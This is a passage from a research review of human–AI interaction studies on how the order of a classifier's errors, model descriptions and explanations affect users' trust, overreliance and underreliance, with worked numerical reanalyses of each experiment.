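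Experiments support the predicted recency effect for mixed evidence. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports a recency effect when evidence conflicted, and a stronger one when the pieces of evidence were further apart in value. Training designed to help people understand the task did not remove the effect.

Hogarth and Einhorn expected primacy under other conditions. People who give a single judgement at the end of a short, simple sequence tend to anchor on the first items. In a long sequence they become less sensitive to new evidence, as if the size of each update shrank quickly. For short sequences of complex items, however, Hogarth and Einhorn expected recency even when people judge only at the end.

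Kitchen-policy users rated the system once, after many outputs, and their lower ratings after a bad start fit the model's prediction of primacy for long sequences. But if we count the nine policies as the items and consider them complex, the model predicts recency. Because the model allows for both results, primacy in a study of AI users supports the model only weakly.

### Insect experts and novices

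Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, tested whether first impressions depend on what the user knows about the subject. They analysed data from 111 people, 55 with at least a year of university courses in entomology and 56 with little or no knowledge of insects. Participants reviewed forty photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a label from a simulated classifier and a blue overlay on part of the picture as an explanation. An entomologist on the team wrote the labels and marked the regions she would use to identify the animal.

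Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong. Half the participants saw all the right ones first, and the others saw all the wrong ones first. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five photographs, and at the end they estimated the classifier's accuracy.

The experts who saw the errors first had lower average trust than each of the other three groups (all p < 0.001). Order did not significantly affect the novices' trust. Nourani and colleagues conclude that only people who know the subject form first impressions of the system.

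Average trust is a poor test of whether users weight early and late cases differently, because it includes ratings made throughout the session. Consider a user who updates by 1/k, so that her estimate is always the share of labels that have been right so far, and who reports it every five photographs. If the right labels come first, her eight reports start at 100 percent, fall to 47.5 percent and average 80 percent. If the wrong labels come first, they start at zero, rise to 47.5 percent and average 17 percent. Her average trust would depend heavily on the order even though she gives every case equal weight.

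The final estimates of accuracy are better evidence, since by then everyone had seen the same forty labels. Order still affected these estimates (F(1, 107) = 14.48), and its effect depended on expertise (F(1, 107) = 13.13). Experts who had seen the right labels first gave higher estimates than the other experts, as primacy predicts. The F values and group sizes imply that this gap was about 1.4 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 0.9 to 1.9, and that there was almost no gap between the two groups of novices. In the kitchen-policy experiment, the corresponding gap in estimates of the system's strengths was about half a standard deviation.

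The experts' comments are consistent with this. Of the 28 who saw the right labels first, 21 wrote that their trust had started high and then fallen. Of the 27 who saw the wrong ones first, only eight reported a rise, eleven said they did not trust the system at all, and five said their trust had fallen, although the classifier had gone from always wrong to always right. One of them noticed the improvement but found the earlier misidentifications "too scandalous" to forgive. The other group saw the same mistakes and judged the system less harshly, so although experts may well count some mistakes more than others, that does not explain the difference between the groups.

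The effect of order was weaker on a general trust questionnaire at the end of the session, and fell just short of significance (F(1, 107) = 3.75, p = 0.055). The experiment did not measure whether participants relied on the labels, because they made no decisions of their own.

The novices' results are weaker evidence about first impressions than they seem. Nourani and colleagues describe no feedback on which labels were wrong, and a person who cannot tell a brown argus from a metalmark butterfly would see forty plausible labels in either order. Novices overestimated the classifier's accuracy in both orders, which fits this account. The researchers acknowledge that novices might react as the experts did if they could recognise errors. The order effect may therefore have depended on the ability to notice mistakes, which feedback could give to anyone.

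The explanations may have made the errors harder for novices to notice. Even when the label was wrong, the overlay marked a region that an entomologist would examine, which gave the label a plausible reason. But every participant saw the overlays, so testing this would require a comparison without them.

### A single large error

The insect classifier failed on half its cases, whereas *When Algorithms Err* (Kim, Yang and Zhang, 2023) studied how one substantial error affects people's reliance on an algorithm's predictions. In the experiments, an error soon after people started using the algorithm reduced their reliance substantially and persistently, while an error after long use had a smaller effect that soon passed.

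Part of this pattern would appear without any bias. Suppose an algorithm makes one mistake in forty predictions, and a user estimates its accuracy as the share of predictions it has gotten right so far. If the mistake comes second, her estimate drops to 50 percent and recovers to only 90 percent after ten predictions. If it comes twentieth, her estimate falls from 100 to 95 percent. An early error is a larger share of the evidence she has seen, so it should lower her estimate more and for longer. After forty predictions, however, her estimate should be 97.5 percent in either case. Primacy in the strict sense requires that users who saw the error early still rely on the algorithm less after both groups have seen the same number of correct and incorrect predictions.

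Kim and colleagues also found that the timing of the error had no significant effect when people had more control over how to use the predictions. In the kitchen-policy task, users had a good deal of control, but order still affected their errors. They chose their own searches and could disagree with the system, though they still had to recognize when a prediction was wrong. Either control does not remove order effects in general, or the freedom to search is not the kind of control that does.

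Timing made less difference to trust in an experiment on legal advice by Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024). Their 208 participants judged each of fourteen legal cases before and after seeing an algorithm's advice. Trust fell significantly whether the errors came early or late, but this result does not show whether the two falls were equally large or lasted equally long.

Researchers sometimes use first impressions to explain a result after the fact. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) expected a debugging exercise to help people rely on an AI system appropriately. Their 234 participants relied on it less afterwards, and the researchers suggest this was because they saw its weaknesses early. That explanation is plausible, but the study did not test the effect of order, and the exercise may have had other effects.

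### Correcting a classifier's explanations

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on order. Pesenti and colleagues were interested in explanatory interactive learning, in which users correct a model's explanations and developers use the corrections to improve the model. If early errors made users careless or hostile, their corrections would be less useful. Pesenti and colleagues doubted that the kitchen-policy result applied to this setting, because users in that study chose their own videos and could not correct the system.

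Participants saw heavily blurred photographs, each containing one face, and a blue box that supposedly showed where a classifier had located it. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. The classifier was fictitious, and the researchers had placed the boxes. Since every photograph contained a face, the supposed classification was always right, and only the explanation (the box) could be wrong.

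The first experiment had 359 participants and forty photographs. Overall, 60 percent of the boxes were right for every participant. One group saw most of the errors early, with 40 percent of boxes right in the first half and 80 percent in the second. Another group saw the reverse, and a third had 60 percent right throughout.

Pesenti and colleagues measured agreement as the share of the classifier's box that the participant's final box covered. Order affected agreement only when the classifier's box was wrong and the face was hard to find.

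| Errors | Agreement with wrong boxes, easy photographs | Agreement with wrong boxes, difficult photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly early | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Evenly spread | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Mostly late | 0.13 | 0.24 |

The gap between easy and difficult photographs was significantly smaller in the group with early errors than in the groups with evenly spread errors (p = 0.027) or late errors (p < 0.001). Pesenti and colleagues interpret this as a small primacy effect, in which early failures made people less willing to accept doubtful boxes later.

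Whether a gap of 0.05 is small depends on the scale. Half of the wrong boxes covered a quarter of the face and the other half missed it entirely, so a participant who left every box unchanged would score 0.125. On difficult photographs, the group with early errors scored about 0.065 above this floor and the other groups about 0.115 above it. Based on the spread that Pesenti and colleagues report for each group, the gap is also about half a standard deviation, similar to the effect of order on errors in the kitchen-policy experiment. However, the gap concerns only eight of the forty photographs, and some of the overlap is accidental, since a participant who cannot find the face may put the box anywhere.

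The group that saw errors spread evenly is especially useful because the kitchen-policy experiment had no comparable group. Nourani and colleagues attributed the extra errors of strong-first users to automation bias, which implies that a good start made people too trusting. In the face experiment, people who had a good start accepted wrong boxes no more often than people who saw errors throughout. Only the group with a bad start behaved differently, accepting fewer wrong boxes. If the same happened in the kitchen-policy experiment, strong-first users were behaving normally and weak-first users had become more vigilant.

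Early errors did not noticeably change the quality of the corrections. Participants' boxes covered 76 percent of the face on average when errors came mostly early or mostly late, and 75 percent when they were evenly spread. A 95 percent interval for the difference between the early and late groups is about 2 points either way, or 3 if the published averages are rounded unfavourably, which excludes a gap of half a standard deviation. The kitchen-policy estimate was uncertain, with an interval that began near 0.1, so both experiments are compatible with a small effect on performance.

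One interaction was significant, between order and the correctness of the box. Participants with late errors corrected wrong boxes slightly better than those with evenly spread errors (70 versus 67 percent). Pesenti and colleagues suggest that this was due to practice or chance. Either way, the result counts against fatigue, which should have made late errors harder to correct.

The researchers combined perceived accuracy and trust into one index from 1 to 7, which averaged 3.06 in the group with early errors and 3.13 in the group with late ones (p = 0.909 across all three groups). People who had become more cautious with difficult photographs did not rate the classifier lower.

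In the first experiment, as in the kitchen-policy design, order also determined when in the session people met the hard cases. The second experiment addressed this weakness. Another 354 participants completed two sessions of forty photographs. In the first session, 40, 60 or 80 percent of the boxes were right, depending on the group. The researchers then told everyone that the model was being updated, made them wait five seconds, and gave all three groups the same second session, with 60 percent of the boxes right.

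The first session clearly affected participants, whose agreement during it averaged 0.42, 0.57 and 0.70 in the three groups. In the second session the groups were almost level, at 0.63, 0.62 and 0.61. Primacy would have given the group with the good first session the highest agreement, but it had the lowest. The data are consistent with a primacy effect of about 0.01 at most. The quality of corrections again differed by no more than a point or two, with the group that had the poor first session doing slightly worse on wrong boxes. Perhaps the apparent improvement made them a little too trusting, although Pesenti and colleagues warn that such a small difference may be noise.

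This is good evidence that a first impression need not survive an update, but weaker evidence about systems that stay the same. Participants believed the model had changed, so they had good reason to discount what they had seen before. Kitchen-policy users heard of no update, and their early experience remained relevant to the end. Repeating the same two sessions without announcing an update would be a much closer test of the kitchen-policy result.

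Pesenti and colleagues adapted their task from a 2020 face detection experiment by Donald Honeycutt, Mahsan Nourani and Eric Ragan. They report that the earlier experiment found that correcting the model lowered people's trust in it, but found no effect of order across sessions. That experiment measured only what people said about the system. Pesenti and colleagues also measured behaviour, and detected an order effect on agreement only there.

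### Impressions formed before use

A user may have an opinion of a system before seeing its first output. *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description* (Chu, Karcz and colleagues, 2025) varied only what people read beforehand. Forty-two students from computer science courses gave a practice job interview over video. Some days later, they rated six of their own answers from 0 to 100 for conciseness and for anxiety. They then read a description of the AI model that had supposedly analysed the interview, and had to pass a short quiz on that description.

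Half of the participants were told that the model was a decision tree a graduate student had trained on 150 interview transcripts. The others were told that it was a neural network from Meta, trained on 63 million news articles and refined on over 100 transcripts. In fact, researchers had scored every interview by hand in the same way. Participants saw these scores for twelve answers, including the six they had already rated, and rated each answer themselves.

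Students who had read about the advanced model gave ratings closer to the system's (p = 0.007) and moved their earlier ratings further towards the system's (p = 0.004). The second result is more informative, because a rating that moves after a person sees the system's score is unlikely to match it by coincidence. In about three out of four random pairings of one participant from each group, the one who had read the advanced description moved further. The students also agreed more with the advanced model's written advice (p = 0.031) and were more willing to apply it (p = 0.044), but these two results would not remain significant after a strict correction for the six measures tested.

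Chu and colleagues found no significant difference in trust (p = 0.269) and suggest that descriptions may affect reliance without affecting trust. But with 21 people in each group, the experiment had only about a one in three chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, so trust may have changed too.

The two groups had different information, so this was not an order effect. In the updating rule, the description sets the starting estimate and how many cases that estimate counts for. Suppose two descriptions lead users to start 30 points apart, and each user gives her starting estimate the weight of five cases. After twelve outputs of the same quality, the users will still be about 9 points apart (30 × 5/17), even if both weigh the outputs perfectly. A gap that lasts through a short session therefore does not show that anyone ignored the evidence.

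The students may also have had little evidence to weigh. Nobody told them whether a score of 70 for anxiety was correct, and there is no agreed right answer. The experiment therefore cannot show whether those who followed the advanced model relied on it too much. It does show that people can form a first impression of a model before they see any output. In an experiment on order, a flattering introduction could make early failures more surprising or lead users to excuse them, but these studies do not test which.

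### Why the results differ

These experiments used tasks other than the kitchen-policy task, so they test whether its order effect extends to other conditions. The comparison below covers the experiments that varied how errors were distributed over many outputs.

| | Kitchen policies | Insects | Faces, one session | Faces, two sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 110 students | 55 experts, 56 novices | 359 online workers | 354 online workers |
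| Cases | Nine policies, with several searches for most | 40 labels | 40 boxes | 80 boxes |
| How users could detect errors | Watching the videos | Knowing the species | Seeing the face through the blur | Seeing the face through the blur |
| Main outcomes | Errors, estimated accuracy | Trust, estimated accuracy | Agreement, quality of corrections, opinion of the model | The same |
| Primacy | In errors and in estimates for strengths | In experts' estimates | In agreement with wrong boxes on difficult photographs | None detected |

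People's opinions of a system show primacy in the kitchen and insect experiments but not in the face experiments. The face experiments varied accuracy less, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Over the first twenty cases, the insect classifier was right 95 percent of the time in one order and never in the other, while the face classifier was right 80 or 40 percent of the time. Under any updating rule of the kind above, the order effect is proportional to this contrast, so the experts' gap of 1.4 standard deviations would shrink to about 0.6. The actual gap in the one-session face experiment was 0.07 standard deviations, with an interval from about −0.2 to 0.3. The comparison is rough because one figure comes from estimates of accuracy and the other from an index that includes trust.

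Differences in how much users had to rely on their general opinion of the system could explain more. A person who can see the face can move the box without considering how good the classifier usually is. The classifier's reputation helps her decide only when the photograph is too blurred for her to tell, and those were the photographs where order affected agreement. Kitchen-policy users had no time to watch most of the videos, so they had to depend on their general opinion of the system. If so, early errors should affect reliance more as checking becomes harder or slower. No single experiment has varied both the order of errors and how hard or slow checking is.

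Expertise and feedback are also hard to separate, because experts in the insect study could supply their own feedback and novices had none. Giving novices the correct name after each photograph would show whether they form first impressions once they can see the errors. Feedback might also weaken primacy, since users who know the result of every case can keep count, as participants in the query-review experiment could. That experiment did not vary order, and the reports of experiments that did vary it describe no feedback after each case.

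The number of cases probably explains little by itself, since the insect experiment and the one-session face experiment both used forty and had very different results for people's opinions. How often people gave ratings may matter more. The insect experts rated their trust eight times during the task. Someone who has just rated her trust 1 out of 7 may be reluctant to contradict herself five photographs later, so the repeated ratings could have strengthened the primacy effect in her final estimate. An experiment could test this by asking half the participants for a rating only at the end.

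The newer experiments also cannot show whether explanations protect users from a misleading start, because everyone in the insect and face experiments saw an explanation with every output. Of the experiments covered here, only the kitchen-policy experiment compared order effects with and without explanations, and it had low power to detect an interaction between the two.

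## Explanations, trust and overreliance with other classifiers

In the query-review experiment, truthful explanations led people to reject fewer of the system's right answers but did not detectably reduce how many of its wrong answers they accepted. In the kitchen-policy experiment, explanations had no detected effect on errors. Other studies have tested explanations with household sensors, product reviews, mazes, loans and car prices. Their results on overreliance conflict, partly because the tasks differ in how easily people can check an output.

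### Confidence in a smart home

The closest task to video activity recognition is recognising what someone is doing from sensors in their home. *Explainable Activity Recognition for Smart Home Systems* (Das, Nishimura and colleagues, 2021) used recordings from a home with motion, door and temperature sensors. A neural network labelled the resident's activity, and four methods each identified the sensor events that had most influenced the label. A template turned these events into a sentence, for example that the activity was bathing because a sensor had detected movement near the shower.

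The participants, 144 Mechanical Turk workers, played remote caregivers of Pat, an elderly patient with dementia. For each activity, they rated the bare label and four versions of it with explanations. Their confidence that the smart home could track Pat accurately rose significantly with SHAP (p = 0.005), the method used in the loan study, and with Anchors (p = 0.027), which looks for a simple rule that is enough to produce the label. It did not rise significantly with LIME, which imitates the network with a simpler model around a single case, or with LIME+, a version that also gives the duration of each event.

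Participants also rated whether the smart home had identified the activity correctly. No method did significantly better than the label alone, and LIME and LIME+ did worse. One LIME explanation attributed cooking to high temperatures near the kitchen and moderate ones near the bathroom. The label was correct, but a reader could easily take the mention of the bathroom thermostat as a sign of an error.

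The gain in confidence was small. The reported statistics imply that SHAP raised confidence by about 0.15 standard deviations over the bare label, and seeing the label beside four explanations may have made it look worse. Das and colleagues report that participants preferred an explanation to the bare label 84 percent of the time, which is close to the 80 percent expected from random choice because four of the five options were explanations.

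These ratings don't show whether people would accept wrong outputs, because every label in the user study was correct. Greater confidence was therefore justified. Participants also made no decisions about Pat's care. Suppose Pat has fallen in the bathroom, and the system reports that she is bathing because it detected movement near the shower. The explanation is truthful and sounds sensible, so the caregiver may become more confident in the system. To measure overreliance, researchers would have to record whether the caregiver accepts the label or calls Pat.

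The study also selected explanations by how sensible they were. Das and colleagues counted an explanation as accurate if it mentioned at least one sensor near the place where the activity would normally happen. By this standard, 92 percent of SHAP's explanations and 64 percent of LIME's were accurate. The standard tests whether an explanation makes sense, not whether it is true. If the network used the bathroom thermostat to recognise cooking, a truthful explanation that mentioned only that thermostat would fail the test.

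### Experts' ratings of video heat maps

A more recent study of video explanations has the same limitation. In *Exploración de las preferencias de usuarios expertos sobre las regiones de importancia*, Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues (2025) asked six AI experts to rate heat maps that marked the regions a network had used to recognise an activity. Six methods produced the heat maps by hiding parts of a video and measuring how the network's prediction changed. The researchers applied the methods to three networks and two video collections, one from YouTube and one filmed in homes.

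Each expert rated 1,080 heat maps from −2 to 2 for how reasonable the highlighted regions seemed. The average rating was 0.29, but individual methods averaged from −0.81 to 1.39, with Video RISE rated highest. Gaya-Morey and colleagues suggest that the experts liked Video RISE because it put smooth highlights on the person performing the action.

All three networks had classified every video correctly, and the experts did not have to decide whether to accept a label. A plausible heat map might not help with that decision. If a network mistakes hair brushing for hair washing, a soft highlight over the head and hands fits both labels. A method that highlighted the nearest person regardless of what the network had computed might also get high ratings.

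Gaya-Morey and colleagues write that they found no earlier work evaluating video explanations from a human perspective, but the cooking-video experiments had done so several years before. Those experiments also measured how people used the system's answers, which the heat-map study did not.

### More acceptance of right and wrong advice

Studies that measure decisions have often found that explanations help, but *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) points out that in many of them the AI was more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people follow it more often would improve their results. In one such study, people were right 65 percent of the time alone and 73 percent with the AI's help, but the AI was right 75 percent of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers.

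Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 users judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was correct on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the law-school questions. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted words or sentences in the reviews and short written arguments for the law-school questions. Everyone learned the correct answer after each case.

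On the beer reviews, people were right 82 percent of the time when working alone, 89 percent with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 percent when they also saw highlights for the AI's answer. Based on the published figures, the 95 percent interval for the effect of the highlights runs from about 2.5 percentage points worse to half a point better, so a useful improvement in overall accuracy is unlikely. The other two tasks also showed no significant benefit from explanations.

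This overall result combines two opposite changes. On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI classified 42 of the 50 beer reviews correctly and eight incorrectly, so a gain of one percentage point on the first group would offset a loss of about five points on the second. Bansal and colleagues graph these changes but give no p-values for them, so the changes are less certain than the overall comparison.

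The book reviews were an exception, with explanations raising accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on books were easy to spot, so participants learned to rely on it less. Their general conclusion that explanations increase acceptance whether or not the AI is right therefore holds for two of the three tasks.

Highlights may increase overreliance by encouraging people to stop reading early. Suppose a review praises a beer in its first sentence and condemns it in the last. If the AI classifies the review as positive and highlights the first sentence, a hurried reader may miss the criticism. Some participants reported skimming the highlighted words. In a pilot study, overreliance was lower when the screen also highlighted words that counted against the AI's answer. For the law-school questions, the researchers had written a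 supporting argument for every option, so even a wrong recommendation came with a plausible justification.

The query-review experiment has a similar pattern, although its small rise in accepted wrong answers could easily be due to chance. The main difference is that explanations improved overall accuracy on the videos but not on the reviews.

One possible reason is that the comparison groups differed. Bansal and colleagues showed the AI's confidence to everyone who worked with it, so they measured only what explanations added to confidence ratings. In the query-review experiment, the explanations included confidence ratings that the answer-only group never saw, and these may have accounted for some of the benefit. Another possible reason is that videos take longer to search. Participants needed about 17 seconds to judge a review and about 49 seconds to answer a video query without explanations,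 so highlights could save them more work on videos.

### When checking is worth the effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that overreliance is a strategic choice to save effort, not an unavoidable bias. In their account, a user can do the task herself, check the system's output with the help of an explanation, or accept the output unchecked. She weighs the effort of each option against its expected benefit, though not necessarily consciously.

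On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found no reduction because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

They tested the account in five studies with 731 participants, who looked for the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. (The sample sizes of the separate studies add up to 1,156, so some of the studies presumably share participants.)

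| What varied | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the maze | 340 | Explanations made no difference to overreliance in easy mazes but reduced it in harder ones |
| Difficulty of the explanation (two studies) | 340 and 286 | Explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to use |
| Payment for a right answer | 114 | Overreliance fell as the payment rose |
| Value placed on explanations | 76 | People valued explanations more when these were easy to use or the maze was hard |

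A numerical example shows how explanations can have such different effects. Suppose a right answer is worth 100 seconds of a user's time, and the system is right 80 percent of the time. Accepting its output unchecked takes no time, so it is worth 80 seconds on average. If the user does the task herself, she always gets the right answer, so this is worth 100 seconds minus the time it takes. The same is true if she checks the explanation, except in the last row, where checking reveals only half of the system's mistakes.

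| Situation | Value of doing the task | Value of checking the explanation | Wrong outputs accepted without explanations | Wrong outputs accepted with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and explanation each take 30 seconds | 70 | 70 | All | All |
| Hard task (60 seconds), quick explanation (10 seconds) | 40 | 90 | All | None |
| Easy task (10 seconds), quick explanation (5 seconds) | 90 | 95 | None | None |
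| Fairly easy task (15 seconds), quick explanation (3 seconds) that reveals half the mistakes | 85 | 87 | None | Half |

With the hard task, the explanation removes overreliance because it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile. With the easy task, the user would have found the mistakes anyway, so the explanation only saves her time. In the last row, the explanation increases overreliance because the user replaces a careful reading with a quick look, which is slightly more worthwhile for the effort but misses half the mistakes.

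The last row could explain the results on beer reviews, where skimming the highlights was quicker than reading everything. If the explanations had taken as much effort as the task, overreliance should have stayed the same, not risen. Persuasion is another possible cause, especially on the law-school questions, where the written arguments probably saved little effort.

More generally, let B be the value of a right answer, p the system's accuracy, d the share of its mistakes that a check reveals, and c the cost of the check. Assuming that the check never leads the user to reject a right output, it is worth more than accepting the output unchecked when

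d × (1 − p) × B > c

In the example, a check that reveals every mistake is worth up to 1 × 0.2 × 100 = 20 seconds. Tripling the payment for a right answer would raise this limit to 60 seconds, which fits the finding that higher payments reduced overreliance. If the system were right 96 percent of the time, a check would be worth only 4 seconds, so the user would skip even the ten-second explanation and accept all of the system's few mistakes.

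This overreliance need not involve automation bias, since the user has only judged that checking is not worth her time. Her judgement may still be bad for other people. A missed fire harms a building's occupants far more than it harms the poorly paid guard who watches the screens, so B may be much lower for him than for them.

The maze studies are good evidence for the account because the researchers directly varied the effort required and the rewards. Applying the account to other experiments is riskier because effort is subjective, and almost any result can be made to fit if effort is estimated afterwards. A fair test on videos would first measure how long people take to check an output with and without an explanation, and then use those times to predict how many wrong outputs they accept.

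### Checking highlighted video segments

Highlighted segments make some of the video system's mistakes much quicker to check than others. Suppose the system wrongly says that someone peels an onion in a two-minute video. The user can watch the highlighted segment in ten seconds and see that it's a potato. With the values used above, checking is worth 90 seconds and accepting the answer unchecked is worth 80, so she should check. Without the highlight, she might have to watch the whole video, which would take more time than the right answer is worth to her.

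A wrong "no" is harder to check, because the user would have to watch all the footage to be sure that nobody peels an onion. The system highlights near misses, which can reveal some mistakes. If it mistook the onion for a potato, it may highlight the peeling of a "potato", and the user will see that it is an onion. But if it missed both the peeling and the onion, it may highlight something else. Suppose the near misses take ten seconds to watch and reveal a quarter of the missed onions. Checking is then worth 80 + 5 − 10 = 75 seconds, less than accepting the answer unchecked.

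The account therefore predicts that highlights will reduce acceptance of wrong "yes" answers more than wrong "no" answers. The query-review experiment cannot test this prediction because Nourani and colleagues do not report the two kinds of answer separately. Its overall results most resemble those for the easy task in the table. Participants caught most of the system's mistakes with or without explanations, and explanations saved them time.

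In the kitchen-policy experiment, the difference between the two kinds of mistake would have been larger. A user could watch one ten-second highlight in each of ten matches in under two minutes, but had no time to search the non-matches for videos the system had missed. This may be another reason explanations had no detected effect on errors.

### Explanations that reinforce beliefs

An explanation can also change what users believe about the task itself. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) studied this in two experiments in *Expl(AI)ned*. They describe the changes as adjustments to people's mental models, meaning beliefs about the world, such as what makes an apartment expensive, rather than beliefs about the AI system.

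In the first experiment, 607 laypeople decided whether to lend money to borrowers who might not repay the loan. They judged each borrower from ten traits, such as patience and competitiveness. Everyone made ten decisions alone, then twenty with an AI's predictions, and then the first ten again without help. During the middle stage, half of the conditions added LIME explanations, which used coloured bars to show how each trait had affected the prediction. Participants got no feedback between decisions.

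| Share of decisions that were right | Before | With the AI | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Predictions and explanations | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

Explanations made people's decisions worse, and the difference remained after the AI was removed. The explanations reinforced participants' existing tendency to avoid very competitive borrowers, by presenting competitiveness as making repayment less likely, rather than causing overreliance on the AI's predictions. When the AI nevertheless predicted that one of the most competitive borrowers would repay, participants who saw explanations overruled it 46.5 percent of the time, compared with 21.2 percent for those who didn't.

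Nearly all of these overrulings must have been mistakes. People with explanations followed the prediction in 53.5 percent of these cases and were right in 53.5 percent. People without explanations followed it in 78.8 percent and were right in 78.9 percent. Within each group, the two rates match this closely only if these borrowers almost always repaid.

The explanations therefore caused underreliance in these cases, apparently without lowering participants' opinion of the AI. Participants expected its predictions to be about 71 percent accurate whether or not they saw explanations. They seem to have given too much weight to one part of the explanation and too little to the prediction as a whole. Something similar may have happened in the query-review experiment, where mismatched explanations reduced agreement but did not detectably lower the system's perceived accuracy.

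The second experiment tested whether people learn more readily from explanations that agree with what they already believe. In it, 153 experts from the German real-estate industry estimated apartment prices per square metre. Before and after the main task, they stated how much they thought the price depended on the city, a balcony and the local share of Green voters. Some worked without AI, some saw an AI's price predictions, and some saw both the predictions and SHAP explanations, which gave each attribute's contribution in euros.

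Experts who saw explanations changed their beliefs by an average of €299, compared with about €165 in each of the other groups. Explanations had more effect when they confirmed an earlier belief, which Bauer and colleagues defined as matching it on whether the attribute raised or lowered the price. For every extra €100 in an explanation, experts' later beliefs moved by about €47 if the explanation confirmed their earlier belief and €30 if it conflicted with it. For beliefs experts had been confident about, the figures were about €45 and €15.

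Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence more readily when it supports an existing belief. They argue that a rational person would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it matched her beliefs. That is true if she is certain how reliable the AI is, but otherwise a surprising explanation is also evidence about its reliability. A real estate agent who has sold hundreds of apartments and reads that a balcony lowers the price may sensibly conclude that the model has made a mistake. To separate bias from this kind of reasoning, an experiment would have to establish how reliable the explanations were and make sure the experts knew it.

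Some experts also applied what they had learned from the explanations where it might not hold. The explanations showed that the AI associated a high share of Green voters with high prices in Frankfurt and Cologne. Participants then estimated the price of an apartment in Chemnitz, a smaller eastern city with a very different housing market. For a district with few Green voters, experts who had seen explanations estimated an average of €3,140, compared with €5,141 for those who had seen only predictions. But their estimates were not significantly less accurate.

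People probably learn less from a classifier's explanations when the videos show cooking, because most people already know what peeling an onion looks like. The insect novices are more likely to learn from them. Someone who cannot identify a butterfly might learn from the classifier's highlights which part of the wing to examine, and keep using that rule without the classifier, even if the rule is wrong.

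### Harmful changes of mind

The studies of reviews and loans compared people's final answers. Recording people's answers both before and after they receive advice measures its influence more directly. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) did this in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, where 200 participants judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. All of them received an AI's recommendation, and 102 also saw SHAP explanations. The researchers had altered some of the AI's input so that its recommendations were right only half the time, and participants never learned which answers were correct.

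In a harmful change of mind, a person gives up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Participants made 0.995 harmful changes and 0.600 helpful ones on average, so the advice left them with about 0.4 fewer right answers each. This imbalance could arise even if people were no more receptive to bad advice than to good. If they were right about 60 percent of the cars at first, they would have had about 3.6 chances to make a harmful change and 2.4 to make a helpful one. Following the AI equally often in both situations would then produce three harmful changes for every two helpful ones, close to the observed ratio.

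Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can both increase and reduce harmful changes. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent (p = 0.006). Participants who found it more transparent also tended to think it more competent and hold it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more harmful changes. Among participants with similar views on competence and responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful changes (p = 0.045).

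The experiment randomly assigned only the explanations, so it cannot show that these attitudes caused the changes of mind. Participants filled in the questionnaire after judging the cars, so someone who had followed the AI several times may have called it competent for that reason. The apparent benefit of transparency also depends on the adjustment for competence and responsibility. Without it, people who found the AI more transparent made slightly more harmful changes. Ratings of transparency and competence were highly correlated (0.77), which makes their separate effects hard to estimate.

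In Matschak and colleagues' study, transparency had almost the same total association with helpful changes (0.174) as with harmful ones (0.173), although they also argue that it encourages reliance more readily than it helps people correct their own mistakes. People who found the AI transparent apparently followed it somewhat more often whether it was right or wrong, as many of Bansal and colleagues' participants did when they saw explanations.

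Comparing people who saw explanations with people who didn't is more informative, because participants were randomly assigned to see them. The correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful changes was 0.105, which is not significant with 200 people. It corresponds to about 0.3 more harmful changes per person over the twelve cars, with a 95 percent interval from 0.1 fewer to 0.7 more. The results are therefore compatible with either no effect or a substantial increase in harmful changes. The experiment would have needed about 700 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of this size.

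## Overconfidence in one's own judgement and attempts to correct it

Whether a person should give up her answer for a system's answer depends on how likely each of them is to be right. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the user is right with probability h, the system is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the system is right is

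p(1 − h) / (p(1 − h) + (1 − p)h)

If a user can tell an onion from a potato in blurred footage 60 percent of the time and a system is right 80 percent of the time, the system is right in about 73 percent of their disagreements. But if the user thinks she is 90 percent accurate, she will estimate that the system is right in only 31 percent of them, keep her answer and usually be wrong. Nourani and colleagues describe an experiment by Sieck and Arkes that shows this kind of underreliance. Participants predicted jurors' opinions of assisted suicide and generally preferred their gut feeling to a model's advice, although the researchers had told them the model was 77 percent accurate.

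Overconfidence can also cause overreliance when users mistake the system's competence for their own. A guard who has reviewed fifty videos correctly because the highlights led him to the right scenes may conclude that he is observant. He may then glance at the next segment, feel sure of what he saw and accept a wrong label. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), the quality of people's work normally reveals their competence, but with AI a novice can produce work that looks like an expert's. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites a study in which students who had practised with unrestricted access to a language model did worse in a later exam without it and did not realise this.

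The kitchen-policy experiment cannot show whether either of these things happened, because it did not measure how sure students were of their answers about the policies.

### Inflated self-assessment and rejected advice

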